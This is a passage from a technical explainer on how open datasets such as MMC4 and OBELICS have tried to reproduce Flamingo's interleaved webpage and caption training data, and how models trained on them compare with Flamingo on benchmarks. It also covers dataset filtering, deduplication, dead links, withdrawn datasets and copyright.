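Wang and colleagues tested the format more directly by changing the marker at the end of each example. On GQA, a benchmark of questions about images, their model scored 39.5 with four examples when each ended with the end-of-chunk token, as in the webpages it was trained on. It scored 39.1 with a marker that ends a turn in a conversation, and 35.0 with one that ends a whole text. The researchers conclude that the end-of-chunk token is important for few-shot learning, but the conversation marker worked almost as well. The end-of-text marker may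 lower the score because it marks what follows as unrelated, even though the examples share a task.

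## How closely have open datasets reproduced them?

Two open corpora of interleaved webpages came out in 2023, MMC4 in April and OBELICS in June. Both are larger than M3W. Models trained on them have come close to Flamingo's scores and sometimes beaten them, but those models also differ from Flamingo in ways unrelated to their webpage data. There are several public substitutes for Flamingo's captioned images, but its video corpus has been harder to replace.

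### MMC4 matches images to sentences

*Multimodal C4* (Zhu, Hessel and colleagues, 2023) added images to C4, a widely used text corpus. C4's text comes from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of webpages. The team looked up the original page behind each of C4's 365 million texts, collected the addresses of its images, and tried to download them in mid-to-late 2022. About 115 million pages had at least one image the team could still download.

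The researchers then removed duplicate and explicit images, along with any image that was under 150 pixels on either side or whose longer side was more than twice the shorter. These limits on size and shape were stricter than DeepMind's.

C4's creators had already deleted parts of each page's text, so Zhu and colleagues used CLIP rather than the DOM to decide where each image belonged. They scored how well each image matched each sentence on its page, and dropped any image that scored below 0.15 with every sentence.

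Suppose the invented bicycle page has lost its layout, leaving three sentences and two photographs. Photograph A shows a lever under the tyre, and photograph B shows the tyre next to the valve. With made-up scores:

| | Let the rest of the air out. | Push the lever under the edge of the tyre. | The hole is usually close to the valve. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph A | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Photograph B | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

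If each photograph simply went to its best sentence, both would end up with the lever. MMC4 allows only one image per sentence, unless a page has more images than sentences, and uses the arrangement with the highest total score. In symbols, it gives each image $i$ a different sentence $\sigma(i)$ so as to maximise

$$\sum_i s_{i,\sigma(i)}$$

where $s$ is the CLIP score. Of the six possible arrangements here, the best puts A with the lever and B with the valve, for a total of 0.27 + 0.24 = 0.51. The sentence about air gets no image. This is a linear assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve without trying every arrangement.

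In MMC4, the one-image rule lowered the average score only from 0.245 to 0.240 and raised the average page's share of sentences with an image from 22% to 34%.

MMC4 uses CLIP to match each image to a sentence, so developers can place the image on either side of that sentence. With M3W, DeepMind had to guess whether an image belonged to the text before or after it. However, CLIP's matching may move images away from where the page's author put them. A photograph of a flat tyre might originally have followed "This is why I always carry a spare", but CLIP will tend to move it to a sentence that describes a tyre more literally.

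Zhu and colleagues checked 836 images from 200 pages by hand. They judged 88% relevant to the page and 80% a good fit for the assigned sentence.

### OBELICS keeps the page's own order

Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues (2023), in *OBELICS*, stayed closer to DeepMind's approach. The team, led by the AI company Hugging Face, used the DOM to keep text and images in the order in which they appear on the page. It started with 25 Common Crawl snapshots from February 2020 to early 2023:

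| Stage | Documents | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with usable text | 41.2 billion | Not counted |
| After removing text that was not English, duplicated or of low quality | 1.1 billion | 3.6 billion links, of which 55% worked |
| After filtering images, paragraphs and whole pages | 365 million | 1.4 billion |
| After opt-outs, removal of explicit images and further deduplication | 141 million | 353 million |

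About one document in 290 was kept. This ratio overstates how much distinct content was lost, because the snapshots often contain many copies of the same page. The language filter alone removed 64% of the documents.

In the last stage, the team first used a service from the company Spawning to find and remove images whose creators had objected to AI training. These images made up 0.047% of the total, or roughly 660,000. Most creators had probably not registered an objection anywhere, so the figure is a poor guide to how many would have refused.

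Deduplication had a much larger effect. The team dropped every image that occurred more than ten times, since some advertisements and browser icons appeared hundreds of thousands of times. It kept only the newest copy of each page, and only one page from any group with identical images. It also deleted paragraphs that recurred on the same website, such as "Share on Facebook", which removed about 15% of the text. The last stage as a whole removed about three fifths of the pages and three quarters of the images.

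Unlike DeepMind, the team published its code, its thresholds and the list of HTML elements that it keeps, so outsiders can find faults in the method. For instance, the software deletes list items because websites often use them for navigation menus. If the steps on the bicycle page were in a numbered list, OBELICS would lose them. Laurençon and colleagues also report that their filter for explicit images often misclassified ordinary portraits of women and made more mistakes with people of colour. DeepMind's filters may have had similar problems, but nobody outside the company can check.

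The sources are public too. The *Daily Mail* supplied the most pages of any site, about 434,000, followed by English Wikipedia with 155,000.

| | M3W | MMC4 | OBELICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 43.3 million | 101.2 million | 141 million |
| Images | 185 million | 571 million | 353 million |
| Images per page (average) | 4.3 | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| Text tokens | Not reported | 43 billion | 115 billion |
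| Position of images | From the page | From CLIP scores | From the page |
| Availability | Not released | Public, with images as links | Public, with images as links |

The OBELICS paper gives slightly higher figures for MMC4, 103 million pages and 585 million images, because it quotes an earlier version.

Duplicates account for part of MMC4's lead over OBELICS in number of images. Laurençon and colleagues found that 60.6% of the images were unique in the version of MMC4 from which Zhu's team had removed most faces, compared with 84.3% in OBELICS. That is about 233 million unique images in the reduced MMC4 and 298 million in OBELICS. DeepMind did not publish the percentage of unique images in M3W.

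OBELICS has a different weakness. Its median page has one image, so at least half of its pages can't train a model to handle several images in a row. M3W's average of 4.3 images per page suggests that it was better in this respect, though a few pages with many images could account for much of that average.

### OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS

Gao and colleagues trained OpenFlamingo on 60 million sequences from MMC4 and 120 million captioned images from LAION-2B. Their 3-billion-parameter model averaged 85% of the matching Flamingo model's scores, and their 9-billion-parameter model averaged 89%.

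OpenFlamingo fell further behind Flamingo as prompts included more examples. The larger model's scores average 92% of Flamingo's with no examples, 90% with four randomly chosen examples and 87% with 32. Gao and colleagues suspect that MMC4 is the cause, because most of its sequences contain few images. When cleaning MMC4, they dropped images whose match with the text that followed scored below 0.24, which removed 43% of the sequences. A cutoff of 0.32 would have kept better-matched images, but removed 89% of the sequences and left most of the rest with a single image.

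Hugging Face trained two models called IDEFICS, with 9 and 80 billion parameters. OBELICS supplied 74% of their training text, and LAION's captioned images 17%. The rest came from Wikipedia pages and the Public Multimodal Dataset (PMD), which combines several public caption collections. These are the scores with 32 examples:

| Benchmark | Flamingo 9B | OpenFlamingo 9B | IDEFICS 9B | Flamingo 80B | IDEFICS 80B |
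|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 106.3 | 99.5 | 98.0 | 113.8 | 116.6 |
| Flickr30K | 72.8 | 61.3 | 64.3 | 75.4 | 81.1 |
| VQAv2 | 60.4 | 53.3 | 57.9 | 67.6 | 65.9 |
| OKVQA | 51.0 | 42.4 | 49.6 | 57.8 | 57.8 |
| TextVQA | 32.6 | 23.8 | 28.3 | 37.9 | 36.7 |
| VizWiz | 44.0 | 44.0 | 43.7 | 49.8 | 50.0 |
| HatefulMemes | 63.5 | 53.8 | 49.8 | 70.0 | 52.5 |

The large IDEFICS matched or beat Flamingo on four of the seven benchmarks. Laurençon and colleagues count four out of eight, but they give no 32-example score for the eighth, VisDial. With eight examples, IDEFICS scored 47.9 on VisDial, against Flamingo's 56.4. The small IDEFICS trailed the small Flamingo on all seven.

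The clearest failure to reproduce Flamingo's results is on HatefulMemes, where the model must decide whether a meme is hateful and random guessing would score 50. Flamingo's 80-billion-parameter model improved from 46.4 with no examples to 70.0 with 32. IDEFICS started higher, at 60.6, but got worse with examples. OpenFlamingo hardly changed with random examples but reached 73.6 when given the 32 most similar memes. Perhaps it can copy the label of a similar meme but cannot infer a general rule from unrelated ones.

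### Why the scores do not isolate the data

OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS use different language models from Flamingo, and this alone can affect scores a great deal. Gao and colleagues tried several language models with the same amount of training data. On VQAv2 with four examples, a small OpenFlamingo scored 27.2 with one language model of about a billion parameters and 43.7 with another of similar size that had also been instruction-tuned. Flamingo lost only 3.1 points on that benchmark when DeepMind trained it without M3W.

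The vision encoders also differ, because the two open models used public versions of CLIP instead of DeepMind's own encoder. Flamingo received images of 320 by 320 pixels, while the open models received images of 224 by 224. The higher resolution probably helped Flamingo read text in TextVQA.

Other differences favour IDEFICS. Its caption data included COCO, as Hugging Face's *IDEFICS* model card acknowledges, so its narrow win on COCO captions is not a fair comparison. VQAv2 and OKVQA also use COCO photographs. A user who asked about this in the Hugging Face forum thread *Direct Comparison with Flamingo and OpenFlamingo* was told that the training text was very unlikely to contain the benchmark questions and answers word for word. That is reasonable, but a model may still find it easier to answer questions about a photograph after training on its caption. Leaving COCO captions aside, the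 large IDEFICS matched or beat Flamingo on three of six benchmarks.

Comparisons between the open corpora have the same problem. Laurençon and colleagues averaged each 9-billion-parameter model's best score on each task, getting 56.5 for IDEFICS and 55.8 for OpenFlamingo. They present this as evidence that OBELICS is better than MMC4, but a 0.7-point difference is too small to support that when the language models and captions also differed.

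A better test would train the same model on each corpus, but only DeepMind could do this with M3W. *MINT-1T* (2024) describes such a test for OBELICS and the webpages in MINT-1T, a newer corpus built in much the same way. With four examples, the model trained on OBELICS averaged 61.2 and the one trained on MINT-1T's webpages 60.9. With another model design, the order reversed, with OBELICS at 64.3 and MINT-1T's webpages at 65.0. Changing the corpus therefore made less than a point of difference, compared with three or four points for changing the design.

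### Substitutes for ALIGN, LTIP and VTP

LAION-2B is a close match for ALIGN, with about 2 billion images with alt-text to ALIGN's 1.8 billion. Gao and colleagues explicitly used it as a replacement for ALIGN, but used nothing in place of LTIP.

PMD is closer to LTIP in style, because some of its parts, such as COCO, have captions that people wrote to describe the picture. But it has only 70 million images, less than a quarter of LTIP's total, and other parts use ordinary web text. The survey *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes one of these, Conceptual Captions, as about 3.3 million image-text pairs made by cleaning up alt-text.

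Developers have since found ways to make descriptive captions instead of looking for websites that already have them. Hugging Face's *Introducing Idefics2*, from April 2024, lists PMD and LAION-COCO, a set of LAION images with model-written captions. *MiniCPM-V 4.5* (2025) describes using software to rewrite alt-text from LAION-2B and other public sets as fluent, complete captions. This has probably made LTIP's captions less valuable for new work than they were in 2022, though synthetic captions can contain a model's mistakes.

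The OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS teams did not train their models on video or test them on video benchmarks. They therefore did not try to reproduce four of the six results on which Flamingo beat the best fine-tuned models.

WebVid was the public dataset closest to VTP in style, but it had only about 10 million captioned stock clips, well under half as many as VTP. Its creators stopped distributing it in 2024 after an objection from Shutterstock, the agency whose clips it used. HowTo100M is larger than VTP, but its text is transcribed speech, which often does not describe what is on screen. Panda-70M has about 70 million YouTube clips captioned by AI models. A team could train a video model on it today, but its type of caption differs from VTP's, and DeepMind took no VTP clips from YouTube.

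### Larger and more varied corpora

MINT-1T contains about a trillion text tokens and 3.4 billion images, roughly ten times as much as OBELICS. Around 90% of the text comes from webpages. The rest comes from PDF files and arXiv papers, which tend to be longer and contain more images. Adding these documents to the training mixture raised the four-example average from 60.9 to 62.3.

This gain came from variety, since every model in the comparison trained on the same number of tokens, 10 billion, which is about 1% of the size of the full corpus. The experiment therefore didn't test whether a corpus ten times larger produces a better model.

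Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) scaled further in *OmniCorpus*, to about 10 billion images. *MiniCPM-V 4.5* lists both OmniCorpus and MINT-1T among its sources of interleaved data.

M3W, MMC4 and OBELICS are all limited to English. *mOSCAR* (Futeral, Zebaze and colleagues, 2024) draws on webpages in 163 languages, but very unevenly. It has 856,000 documents in Tosk Albanian and fewer than 3,000 in Assamese, a language with millions of speakers.

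*Chitrakshara* (2026) helps to fill such gaps for India. It has 50 million documents and 193 million images in 11 languages, also from Common Crawl, which makes it about the size of M3W. It is probably the most significant new interleaved corpus of 2026 to reproduce M3W's format, because it offers data on that scale in languages that the earlier corpora mostly left out.

### Dead links, withdrawn data and copyright

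MMC4 and OBELICS provide image links rather than images. As links break, a team that downloads either corpus in 2026 will get fewer images than its creators did, and two teams that download it at different times will get different data. When Hugging Face first tried the image links for OBELICS, 45% failed, although none of the snapshots it used was much more than three years old. DeepMind avoids this problem with M3W because it stored the images.

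Missing images especially harm interleaved data. If three of a page's four photographs are gone, the page no longer helps a model to connect several images, and text such as "as the next picture shows" refers to nothing. Developers differ in how many missing images they accept. The *MiniCPM-V 4.5* team removed samples with broken images. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes discarding a page from Common Crawl or the developers' own crawler only if more than 90% of its image downloads failed.

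LAION withdrew LAION-5B, which includes LAION-2B, in December 2023 after Stanford researchers found links to child sexual abuse material in it. In August 2024, LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. Anyone repeating OpenFlamingo's training now has to use slightly different data.

Recent models still use the older datasets. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (January 2026) lists LAION and COYO, another public collection of image-text pairs, and *Apertus 1.5* (October 2026) lists the arXiv part of MINT-1T. This is only indirect evidence that a newcomer could obtain these datasets, because established developers may have kept old copies.

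Copyright is the least settled issue. Hugging Face released OBELICS under a licence that permits reuse, but the people who made the pages and pictures keep their rights. Users must comply with the original terms, and the researchers accept no liability if they do not. No user can realistically check all 141 million pages. Laurençon and colleagues considered it impractical to ask for explicit consent and relied on the opt-outs.

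*IntReal* (2026) uses only seven sources, all of which allow people to collect and redistribute their content, including the travel guides Wikivoyage and Wikitravel. Its dataset has 100,000 sequences of text and images, about one for every 430 pages in M3W.
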